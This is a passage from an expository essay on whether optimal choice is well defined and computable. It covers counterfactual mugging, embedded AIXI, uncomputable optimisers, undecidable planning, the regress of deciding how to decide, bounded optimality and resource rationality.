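This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing would give 1 and always leaving would give 0.

Now suppose he sees an exit. If 300 drivers follow this plan, all 300 reach the first exit and 200 reach the second, so it seems reasonable for him to be 60% confident that he is at the first. Reconsidering p with those odds, he expects

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

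since from the second exit he gets 4 for leaving and 1 for continuing. This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. So he seems to have a reason to change his mind, although he has learned only that he has reached an exit, which he knew would happen. If he acts on this reasoning at every exit, his average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver controls only his present action, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he would continue there with probability 2/3, continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

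That removes the contradiction, but choosing an action still can't replace choosing a policy. Leaving, continuing and any mixture of the two are equally good, so comparing them gives him no reason to prefer 2/3 to any other probability. The tie also depends on the 60%. If he thought he was equally likely to be at either exit, continuing would be worth 1.5 and leaving 2.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless choice

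The best policy and the best action differ more sharply in counterfactual mugging, a problem Nesov described in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
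| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy. After tails, the agent knows that it will not get the $10,000 and that paying would only lose it $100. An optimal policy normally stays optimal after every history it can reach, but this one doesn't because the reward after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

A card game from Demski and Garrabrant has the same structure but needs only an opponent who understands how the player thinks. Alice draws a high or a low card, each equally likely, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that the card is high, and has an incentive to be honest. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. If she draws a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or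 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always answers one half, and she loses only 25 cents.

Similarly, if other drivers know that a self-driving car always gives way, they can cut in front of it, so its journey time depends on its policy as well as on what it does at each junction.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, acts on the policy that was best according to the beliefs it had before it observed anything. It pays when the coin lands tails, and in Newcomb's problem it takes only the closed box. If Alice follows the theory, she hides her low card. The theory's defenders point out that an agent able to rewrite itself before the toss would make itself into one that pays. An updateless agent gets the same benefit without foreseeing the need to rewrite itself. It is also harder to manipulate. A predictor who reveals her predictions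 can steer an agent by choosing what to tell it, but an agent that settles its responses in advance can choose ones that make this unprofitable.

The obvious objection is that the coin has landed tails, so the agent gives up $100 for the sake of a result it knows did not occur. Being committed to paying may be useful, but an agent that never made the commitment could still be right to refuse. This is much like Meacham's disagreement with Arntzenius and colleagues about whether to judge Eve by her separate choices or by her whole policy.

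The theory's recommendations also depend heavily on the prior. Suppose there are equally many predictors that give $10,000 on heads only to agents that would refuse to pay, and the agent can't tell the two kinds apart. Paying is then worth $2,450 on average and refusing $2,500. An ordinary agent can correct a poor prior as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent keeps evaluating its policies by the original prior.

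It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. If the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, the result doesn't depend on chance, and the agent has to judge its policies as if it did not know a mathematical fact it can now calculate. Demski and Garrabrant list how to combine updateless choice with mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. They also object that the earlier self must foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do. The sailors who had never heard of the Sirens, for instance, could not have chosen a policy for meeting them.

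Updateless choice therefore gives a definite optimum only if the agent starts with a complete list of possibilities and a prior it is willing to keep. The agent has both in the coin version of counterfactual mugging. The case for paying there seems strong to anyone choosing how to build an agent, but it is weaker for an agent that already exists and has just seen tails.

### Versions of AIXI that include themselves

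AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. The most direct way to embed AIXI in its environment is to make it predict its own actions as well as its observations and rewards. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

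The "joint AIXI" agent treats the entire history, including its own actions, as the output of one unknown program, and weights the possible programs by a universal prior. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under this model. Its actions count as evidence about which program is running, so it reasons roughly as evidential decision theory recommends.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and gets that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's model learns this rule whatever the agent does, but they prove that joint AIXI's model fails to learn it for some sequences of actions. On those sequences, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the actual rewards shrinks toward zero as the sequence continues, while the probability from ordinary AIXI's model never drops below a fixed positive number.

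These sequences are uncomputable, and the proof in effect lets an adversary choose them. Joint AIXI's hypotheses don't include its own behaviour, so it is hard to guarantee anything about how it will act. But Joint AIXI may never produce a sequence that misleads it, so it is still unknown whether it behaves well in reasonable environments.

Some programs in the prior stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter also prove the more encouraging result that if the model rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the agent does. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance. They have confirmed that naive self-prediction can fail, but not that an agent using it would act badly.

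*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, also replaces separate models of agent and environment with a single model. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent's behaviour and everything else. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as on what it observes. To choose, it sets aside its prediction of what it will do and finds the policy with the highest expected reward, given what it expects to follow each action.

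This avoids dividing zero by zero by requiring the agent to give every possible history some positive probability. The agent can do this by including just one universe in which everything happens at random. But the cosmic-ray example shows that a prediction can be well defined and still be absurd.

The main benefit is in dealing with similar agents. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so an agent that treats the other's choice as fixed defects. But an agent that believes its opponent is 90% likely to make the same choice as it does expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs follow from preferring simple hypotheses, because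 a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

If the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions of itself and of others become accurate over time. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains an agent whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses. Joint AIXI doesn't meet it, but Meulemans and colleagues construct a class of universes that does, using idealised predictors that can predict programs that consult them.

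An optimum is still harder to define here than for AIXI. Changing AIXI's prior doesn't change its environment, so we can compare how well it does with different priors. An embedded agent's policy is part of the universe, so changing its prior can change its policy and therefore the universe. Meulemans and colleagues instead prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always takes the $5 and wrongly expects nothing from the $10 seems to meet this definition.

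## Whether the optimum can be computed

Even if a best option exists and the agent knows what each option leads to, it still has to work out which option is best. It may want to compute the value of the best option, find an option that has that value, or find one whose value comes close. These three tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, someone may know that a safe holds $80 without knowing the combination.

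### Two nearly equal peaks

A computer can't store most real numbers exactly, so the theory of computing with them relies on approximations. A real number is computable if some program can calculate it to any requested accuracy. A function is computable if some program can calculate its value to any requested accuracy, given good enough approximations of the input.

Suppose an agent has to choose a number from 0 to 1, and the payoffs form two narrow peaks. The peak at 0.1 has height 1 and the peak at 0.9 has height 1 + d, where d is a tiny number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent can calculate d to as many decimal places as it likes.

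The highest payoff is whichever is larger, 1 or 1 + d. An error of a millionth in d changes this by at most a millionth, so the agent can compute it to any accuracy. But the best choice jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 as d rises past zero. If d is exactly zero, the agent sees 0.000…, and however many zeros it reads, a later digit could still be different. *Computability and analysis* (2012) explains that a program can decide which of two computable numbers is larger if they are unequal, but may compare digits forever if they are equal.

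A program that has to answer must stop reading at some point. Suppose it stops after 50 zeros and chooses 0.1. It would also choose 0.1 if the 60th digit were a 1 and d were positive, although the best choice would then be 0.9. So no program can guarantee an answer less than 0.4 away from a best choice for every d. A program that always answers 0.5 is never more than 0.4 away, but its answer has almost no value because it lies between the peaks. Choosing 0.1 after 50 zeros gives a value at most 10^−50 below the best. An option with nearly the best value is therefore easy to find, though it may be far from the best option.

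For any particular d, a very short program gives a best choice, since it only has to print 0.1 or 0.9. But no single program can give a best choice for every d.

### A function with no computable best point

In 1955 Andrzej Grzegorczyk asked whether every computable function on the numbers from 0 to 1 reaches its maximum at some computable number. According to *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016), Daniel Lacombe in 1957 and Ernst Specker in 1959 (*Der Satz vom Maximum in der Rekursiven Analysis*) showed that some do not. Such a function has a maximum, but no program computes a point where the function reaches it. This result is stronger than the one about the two peaks because it concerns a single fixed function.

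One way to construct such a function is as follows:

1. List all programs and run them in parallel. If program n calculates a number accurately enough to place it inside an interval of length 1/2^(n+1), mark that interval.
2. Start with a payoff of 1 everywhere, and make a dip across each marked interval. If the interval appears at step s of the run, make the dip at most 1/2^s deep.
3. The resulting function is computable, because intervals that appear late hardly change it.
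4. Every computable number lies inside a marked interval, so its payoff is below 1.
5. The marked intervals have a total length of at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so they can't cover everything. The points they miss have a payoff of 1, and none of them is computable.

A program can still easily get close to the maximum by trying one fraction after another until it finds a payoff above 0.999. The same approach works for any computable function on this range, because the function's maximum value is computable.

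*Cheap Non-standard Analysis and Computability* (2018) proves that a best point is computable if there are no other best points near it. A program can cut the surrounding range into ever smaller pieces and discard each piece once its highest payoff is found to be below the overall maximum. The remaining pieces close in on the single best point. With many best points, the program also has to choose which pieces to follow. Brattka (2021), in *Limit computable maximum (Giovanni Lagnese)*, describes this as equivalent to finding an endless path through an infinite binary tree. A program can discover that a branch ends, but it can't in general confirm that a branch goes on forever.

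A program can always approach the leftmost best point from below by discarding pieces from the left, but it may never be able to determine how close it is.

### Optimisers that no program can approximate

Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Computability of Optimizers*, extend the reasoning about the two peaks to problems with adjustable parameters, such as prices or data. They call a best option an optimiser. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

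- The parameters are computable real numbers, which a program receives as a series of ever better approximations.
- Some rule assigns one optimiser to each setting of the parameters.
- A computable path through the settings crosses from one region to another at a single point, and the optimisers in the two regions are always at least some distance κ apart.
- A program can tell which region an optimiser belongs to.

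Therefore, no program can approximate the optimiser for every setting to within a fixed error smaller than κ/2. In the example with two peaks, κ is 0.8. If a program can also use the parameters themselves to tell the two regions apart, the result holds under a looser definition of computability, which only requires that computable sequences of inputs lead to computable sequences of outputs.

Lee and colleagues apply the theorem to several standard problems.

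| Problem | What no program can approximate in general | Error that no program can guarantee to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a neural network with nine adjustable weights to at least 14 data points | The best weights | 4 |
| Dividing money among stocks to maximise the expected logarithm of the return | The best portfolio | 1 |
| Sending messages through a noisy channel with at least three input symbols | The best frequencies for the symbols | 1 |
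| Linear programming | The best plan | 1/2 |

Linear programming means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Suppose a factory can make one tonne in total of two products, with profits of 1 and 1 + d per tonne. It earns most by making only the more profitable one, so the best amount of the first product drops from 1 tonne to 0 as d rises past zero, while the highest possible profit hardly changes.

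The theorem also limits methods that are known to converge. Thomas Cover's 1984 algorithm produces a sequence of portfolios that converges to an optimal one, but no program can tell, for every set of stocks, when the sequence has come within a given distance of that portfolio.

These results depend heavily on treating the parameters as real numbers. If the factory receives d as a fraction, it can check whether d is above zero, and Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 how to solve linear programs with whole-number coefficients efficiently. Every number stored in a real computer has finitely many digits, so the theorem doesn't prevent a computer from solving the stored problem exactly. The theorem matters when the stored digits stand for a measured quantity, because the optimiser for the rounded problem may be far from the optimiser for the true one. But if the factory knows that d is at least a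 thousandth away from zero, four decimal places are enough to tell whether d is above zero. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the neural network result is also limited because it concerns the weights, whereas most users care about what the network does, and very different weights may do equally well.

Boche, Pohl and Poor (2025), in *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees*, study the Gauss–Seidel method, which improves one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed. They assume a computable continuous function that is convex in each variable separately, on a box with computable corners. Even when some minimisers are computable, the method may be unable to find one with a guaranteed accuracy, either because no program can carry out one of the steps or because the method always converges to an uncomputable minimiser.

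In *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions*, Huffmann and Boche (2025) consider compression that allows some errors, as with images or sound. The rate distortion function gives the smallest number of bits per symbol for a permitted level of error. They find that this number is usually computable, but the random coding rule that achieves it is not computable in general, even for simple measures of error. The earlier proofs did not cover this problem because the best rule also depends on how the user measures error and how much they allow.

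### Planning when the state is hidden

A finite Markov decision process is fairly easy to solve if the agent can see which state it is in. In a partially observable one, the agent's observations may leave it unsure of the state. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, prove that some basic questions about partially observable processes are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every instance.

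In an extreme version, the agent observes nothing, so its plan is a list of actions. The problem is to decide whether any list reaches the goal with a probability above one half. A program that tries the lists one by one will eventually find one that works if one exists. Otherwise it may search forever, because there is no limit on how long a useful plan might be, even though there are only finitely many states.

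Madani and colleagues show that whether any policy's value exceeds a given threshold is undecidable even when rewards are discounted. The best value can still be approximated ever more closely, but if it exactly equals the threshold, these approximations will never show that no policy exceeds it. Without discounting, no algorithm can even approximate the best value in every case.

With discounting, an agent can ignore the distant future. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Everything after step 66 is then worth at most 10 × 0.9^66, or just under 0.01. The best plan for the first 66 steps is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible value, and a program can find it by checking every plan. *On the Computability of AIXI* uses the same kind of cut-off to show that an epsilon-optimal policy is computable in any computable environment that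 never stops producing observations, if the discount weights are also computable.

But checking every plan is impossible in practice. With two possible observations at each step, a plan has to specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^65 = 2^66 − 1 situations. With two actions, there are 2^(2^66 − 1) deterministic plans, a number with about 22 billion billion digits. Working backwards from the last step avoids listing the plans, but without another shortcut it still has to cover 4^66 histories, or about 5 × 10^39.

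### How far AIXI is from computable

AIXI doesn't know its environment, which makes its task harder still. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks how uncomputable yes-or-no questions are by how many times "there is" and "for every" must alternate in stating them. To say that a program halts is to say that there is a step at which it stops. Whether it halts on every input is a question one level higher, because it asks whether for every input there is such a step.

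| Level | Example | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable, Δ1 | Is this number prime? | Always give the right answer |
| Σ1 | Does this program ever halt? | Confirm a yes, but perhaps run for ever if the answer is no |
| Limit computable, Δ2 | Does program A halt while program B runs for ever? | Make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, with no signal that they have |
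| Π2 | Does this program halt on every input? | In general, not even that |

A program can answer the question about programs A and B by running both and guessing "no" until A halts, then "yes" unless B halts too. It changes its guess at most twice. The next level, Δ3, contains the questions a program could settle by guessing this way if it also had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts.

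The expected reward of each of AIXI's actions, assuming it acts optimally afterwards, is limit computable. A program can run all possible environments in parallel, add the weight of each one as it reproduces the history, and keep improving its estimates. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains why choosing the best action is harder. Suppose the estimates for left and right both approach 0.5 but keep alternating in which is higher. The program's choice then switches forever. Either action would be optimal, but the program can't determine that they are tied. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, AIXI's policy is in Δ3.

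An epsilon-optimal agent doesn't need to detect ties. It can, for example, keep its current choice until another action looks better by a set margin, so small fluctuations don't make it switch. Leike and Hutter prove that an epsilon-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine. Epsilon can shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate.

They also conclude that AIXI itself is not limit computable, but this depends on how they define value. Hutter's original formula for an infinite lifetime counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues without further rewards. The original formula assigns a higher value to the second action. Under this formula, and for some universal machines, even an epsilon-optimal AIXI is not limit computable.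 The positive result uses a corrected formula that counts every reward received, which places exact AIXI in Δ3. The proof that optimal policies may not be limit computable under the corrected formula uses a specially built environment instead of AIXI's own mixture, so it doesn't show this for AIXI itself.

Wyeth and Hutter find that how an agent values histories that stop also matters for more general utility functions. If the utility function is continuous and a program can approach it from below, then a program can also approach the optimal value steadily from below, as long as the agent values a history that stops by its worst continuation. If the agent treats stopping as death, this can fail, for example when some rewards are negative.

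Under either formula, AIXI is not computable for any universal machine. Suppose some program computed its policy. We could then build an environment that runs this program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight, say one in a million. While AIXI follows its policy there, it receives no reward, and the reward it expects falls toward zero. Once it expects less than a millionth of the maximum, departing from the policy has a higher expected reward, which is at least a millionth of the maximum. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

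Requiring only epsilon-optimality doesn't always make AIXI computable either. For one universal machine, Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which the agent sees a signal that stands for some program. One action then yields a reward of 1/2 forever, and the other yields 1 forever if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. The environment has so much weight that any agent within 1/9 of the optimum must take the second action exactly when the program halts. Such an agent would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

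Randomising is another way to deal with ties. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that predicts the output of programs, including programs that call the oracle, and may answer at random when a prediction falls exactly on a threshold. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that in environments built from such programs, an agent with access to the oracle can follow an exactly optimal policy, because tied actions are equally good. The oracle is limit computable, so this policy is too.

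### Whether an uncomputable target is well defined

One could argue that an objective nobody can compute is not really an objective. Leike and Hutter come close to this view when they require any ideal of a "perfect agent" to be limit computable. They reason that an ideal no ordinary program can approach would be useless for guiding research. Constructive mathematicians go further and don't accept that something exists unless there is a method for finding it.

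The opposing view is that a definition only has to fix what counts as a right answer. *On Non-Computable Functions* (1962) makes this point about functions. A mathematician must properly define a function before showing that no program computes it, so anyone who accepts such examples accepts that some well-defined functions are not computable. The function B in de Blanc's proof is one such function, since each of its values is a definite number even though no program can compute them all.

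The second view seems right about definiteness. The leftmost best point of Specker's function is one specific number, and a program can approach it. That point is much better defined than the complete rankings of infinite welfare streams, which have no explicit description. AIXI's policy is also definite once someone has fixed the universal machine, the discounting and a rule for ties.

An optimum can be well defined and still not help an agent choose. Limit computability is a weak requirement for a policy meant to guide action, because the agent has to act at a particular moment and cannot tell whether its current guess is the final one. An agent that needs a guaranteed answer should require a computable epsilon-optimal policy. Discounted planning in a known computable environment meets that requirement, at least for an agent with unlimited time, but AIXI does not meet it for every universal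 machine.

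## The best an agent can do with limited computation

An agent that can't compute the best option might still aim for the best result it can get after accounting for the resources its own computation uses. Several proposals keep the idea of a maximum in this way, by applying it to something the agent can achieve. The simplest counts the resources used to search for options as part of the outcome.

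### When to stop searching

Suppose someone is selling a house. Each offer costs 0.02 to get and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier offers were. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on the mathematics of stopping, derives the best rule. Let s be the average amount this rule earns after costs. A seller who turns down an offer is back where they started, because the money they have already spent is gone either way. They can expect to earn s by continuing, so they should accept the first offer of at least s.

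At this threshold, one more look is worth exactly what it costs. The next offer is higher than s with a probability of 1 − s, and if it is higher, the difference is (1 − s)/2 on average. So

0.02 = (1 − s)²/2,

which gives s = 0.8. One offer in five is that high, so the seller needs five looks on average, at a total cost of 0.1. The offer they accept averages 0.9, which leaves 0.8.

This seller takes the first offer that meets a fixed standard, even though a better one would eventually come. That standard is the result of maximising, though the behaviour looks like satisficing to an observer. The standard would be 0.9 if each look cost 0.005, and 0.6 if each look cost 0.08. It stays the same if the seller can return to earlier offers, because an offer that was too low before is still too low when the prospects from continuing haven't changed.

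If searching carried no penalty, there would be no best rule, as in the button problem. The penalty creates a maximum, much as discounting does in the button problem.

But the seller pays nothing to work out the rule. If the calculation cost 0.4, following the rule would leave only 0.4, and the seller would do better to accept the first offer, which leaves 0.48 on average. The seller would already have to know what the rule would earn to know that accepting the first offer is better.

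### Deciding how to decide

Savage raised this problem in 1967. Someone who bets on a remote digit of pi must compute that digit to comply with expected utility theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The threat of paradox comes from a regress, in which deciding how long to deliberate takes deliberation, so the agent also has to decide how long to spend on that, and so on. People do stop deliberating in daily life, and Lin (2014) describes the problem as explaining what would make stopping rational.

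The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that a regress of this kind is enough to refute a theory of intelligent action. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, disagrees. Game theorists assume that all players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on without end, and this causes no trouble. Mongin counts a regress of decisions as harmless if every level beyond a certain point gives the same answer. He then uses a simple version of a model he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988 to argue that the regress of optimisation can fail this test.

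Suppose a firm should hire eight workers if the wage is $10 and three if it is $20. It pays programmers to write its hiring rule, who charge more for a rule with more distinct answers.

1. The best rule, ignoring programming costs, is "eight at $10, three at $20". It has two answers.
2. Once the firm counts the cost of that rule, it can do better. If the wage is $10, the cheaper rule "always eight" gives the same result, and if the wage is $20, so does "always three".
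3. But picking one of those cheap rules according to the wage is itself a rule with two answers. When the firm counts the cost of that rule, it replaces it for the same reason, and so on at every level.

Under this assumption about costs, the regress settles only if the best number of workers is the same at every wage. Mongin concludes that optimising is sometimes irrational.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the firm hires the same number of workers at every level. Only the method of choosing changes, since each level omits the cost of consulting the wage, which is counted only at the next level. In other cases the action could change too. If an exact rule earned 100 and cost 8, while a rule of thumb earned 95 and cost 1, counting the cost would make the rule of thumb better, by 94 to 92.

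A defender of optimisation can reply that every decision rule leads to a regress, but Mongin answers that some of these regresses settle. An agent could optimise up to some level and then always keep the rule from the level below. This may be very inefficient, but the rule never changes again. He presents his case as an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and accepts that it depends on what the costs are like. The regress would be quite different if, for example, the wage didn't affect the costs at every level.

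### Lipman's answer to the regress

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) treats the regress as a task for the person modeling the agent. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. In standard theory, an agent that knows the number also knows the prize. Lipman lets the agent be uncertain until it has done the calculation, so it may assign some probability to a logically impossible result.

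The agent could also test the number on a computer, so it now has more than two options. It may not know how long the test would take, which gives it further options, such as reading a book on algorithms, and these bring further uncertainties. Lipman looks for a set of options at which this process stops because the set already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about any option in it.

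The finite levels (1, 2, 3 and so on) are not generally enough, because a procedure could use one computation from every finite level, and no finite level contains that procedure. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the finite ones, then another after that, and continues transfinitely, counting past infinity. He proves that this always reaches a level that adds nothing new. Roughly, this is because one procedure can use only so many different computations, so every procedure at a high enough level already belongs to a lower one. The finite levels are enough for an agent that can take only a limited number of steps and learn only a limited amount at each step.

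The agent doesn't have to think through all these levels. The modeller uses them to describe all of the agent's options as the agent perceives them, including every way of thinking further. Lipman argues that the agent must then choose whatever seems best to it, because we could not explain why it would choose anything else.

So we can assume without contradiction that an agent with limited reasoning uses the decision procedure it thinks is best. But Lipman's proof doesn't provide a way to construct the set of options, and he takes the agent's perceptions as given. These perceptions may be badly wrong and may depend on how someone presents the problem. For example, an agent looking at a table of 45,000 strategies is more likely to notice that one is worse than another if the two are in adjacent rows than if they are 20,000 rows apart.

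The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any option seems best. It puts almost no conditions on the agent's utilities, so a player of the number-choosing game still has no best choice.

### The best program for a machine

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, evaluate whole programs instead of single acts. A chess program that searches every line of play would eventually choose the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long. A program could instead look for the best sequence of calculations to run before each move, but finding that sequence is often harder than choosing the move. Their alternative, bounded optimality, starts from a particular machine M and the programs that can run on it. A program l is bounded-optimal if it has the highest value of

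V(l) = Σ p(E) × U(l, E),

where the sum runs over the possible environments E, p(E) is the probability of each, and U(l, E) is the utility of what happens when M runs l in E. The formula has no separate term for the cost of thinking. A program that thinks for too long acts too late, and loses utility as a result.

A maximum exists because there are finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can store 2^26 bits, so there are at most 2^(2^26) different programs it could hold. That number has about 20 million digits, but a finite list of expected utilities always has a highest one. The only other requirement is that every program has a definite expected utility, which may not be true if utilities are unbounded.

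The best program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose a mail-sorting machine can run only one of three procedures for reading addresses, and scores nothing if the next letter arrives before the procedure has finished. That letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds.

| Procedure | Value if it finishes | Running time | Expected value | Expected value on a machine twice as fast |
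|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

B is best on the first machine and C on the faster one. Which program is best also depends on the environment, since C would be best on the first machine too if no letter ever arrived within seven seconds of the previous one. It depends on the utility function as well, which belongs to the designer and need not appear in the program. The probabilities p(E) raise the same difficulty as AIXI's prior, since someone has to choose them.

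Russell and Subramanian can find the best program for simple sorters of this kind, including programs that run several procedures in turn. In a simulation with letters arriving at random, about six a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network. They write that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. Nobody could test all the programs, and it would be hard to work out even one program's expected score against a population of grandmasters. Finding the best program may therefore be at least as hard as the problem the program is meant to solve.

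Bounded optimality also just moves the regress from the agent to its designer. The agent doesn't have to decide how long to deliberate, because its program already determines that. But the definition doesn't count the time it takes to find the program, so a designer with limited time still has to decide when to stop looking.

Russell and Subramanian therefore offer a weaker standard, under which a program only has to match other programs when its machine is faster than theirs by some fixed factor. One program can meet this standard whenever the deadline comes, as long as it receives a signal when time is up. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. If the deadline comes after seven seconds, the eight-second procedure is at least as good as any that takes seven. Running all the procedures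 up to that one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, and a machine four times as fast finishes them in under four. The same factor is enough for any deadline.

### Resource rationality

Cognitive scientists apply a similar idea to people in resource-rational analysis. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes this approach as including a penalty for using cognitive resources in the agent's utility function. The best policy then balances good results against mental effort, so a crude shortcut can be better than a careful calculation.

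In the simplest version, an agent keeps thinking as long as it expects the next step to improve its decision by more than the value of the computation the step uses. Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 6 or 12. Without further thought, the agent would choose A, because B is worth 9 on average. If it checks B first, it has an even chance of gaining 2, so the check is worth making if the computation it uses is worth less than 1.

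This rule can stop too early. Suppose B is worth 14 if two independent conditions both hold, each with probability one half, and 4 otherwise. If the agent checks one condition and finds that it holds, B is worth 9 on average, still less than A. The first check alone never changes the decision, so it has no value under the rule. But an agent that makes the second check whenever the first succeeds has one chance in four of gaining 4. If each check lowers the payoff by 0.5, the agent gains 1 on average from choosing better and loses 0.75 on average from checking. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a 2022 model of human planning by Callaway and colleagues accounts for this by valuing each computation based on the ones that will follow it.

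People who ignore information may be unable to process it, or may not think it worth the effort. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Participants had to choose which of two colours was more common in a display. In the standard phase, at least some of the trials included the most common colour in the display as one of the two options. In the adjusted phase, the researchers replaced half of those trials with comparisons between two less common colours. Participants couldn't predict when these would come up, and could do well on them only by keeping track of the full distribution of colours. A fixed limit on capacity should affect people in the same way in both phases, whereas people who simplify to save effort should take in more when the task requires it.

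*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares people with AI models that reason at length before answering, and suggests that the two differ in how long they treat further searching as promising. A person who fails quickly may have judged that more work had little value. The study proposes testing whether the models' extra work is worthwhile by giving them randomly chosen limits on how much they can write before answering the same questions. Without such a test, it is hard to know whether people give up too early or models continue too long.

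The same difficulty affects resource rationality in general. Almost any behaviour is optimal under some assumed penalty for effort, so researchers need evidence about the penalty that doesn't come from the behaviour they want to explain. Defining the best compromise between accuracy and effort also doesn't show that an agent can reach it. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) distinguishes between how a limited agent should depart from ideal Bayesian reasoning and what a computational procedure can carry out.

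### Pollock's case against optimal acts and plans

The philosopher John Pollock rejects the "optimality prescription", the rule that a rational agent should choose the act with the highest expected value. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), he imagines a person choosing between going to a film and staying at home with a book. The film is worth 10 and the book 7, but there is a 50% chance that a bus strike will prevent the person from reaching the cinema. The expected value of going is still 10, because it is an average over what happens if the person does go. If a failed attempt is worth 2, trying to go has an expected value of only 6, so the person should stay at home.

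The usual solution is to treat "try to go", rather than "go", as the option. Pollock replies that people can be unable even to try, and that no act is certain to succeed, since even moving a finger fails if the finger turns out to be paralysed. Instead, he applies expected value to conditional policies, which specify what to do if certain conditions hold. This corrects the list of options, but the agent still maximises expected value.

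Pollock goes further in *Against Optimality*. Acts often have value only as parts of a plan, so an agent has to compare plans, and he argues that there is usually no best one. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is worth 10 and delivering it to office 2 is worth 8. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery is worth 13, which beats just delivering it to office 1. Delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, and the robot can improve on that by adding another errand. If a plan is rational only when no other plan is better, the robot cannot rationally adopt any plan.

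This argument depends on comparing plans of different lengths. A plan for the agent's whole life can't be extended, so one such plan could be optimal. Like Savage, Pollock answers that no real agent could construct a whole-life plan. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for 2^300 situations, or about 10^90, which is more than the estimated 10^78 elementary particles in the universe.

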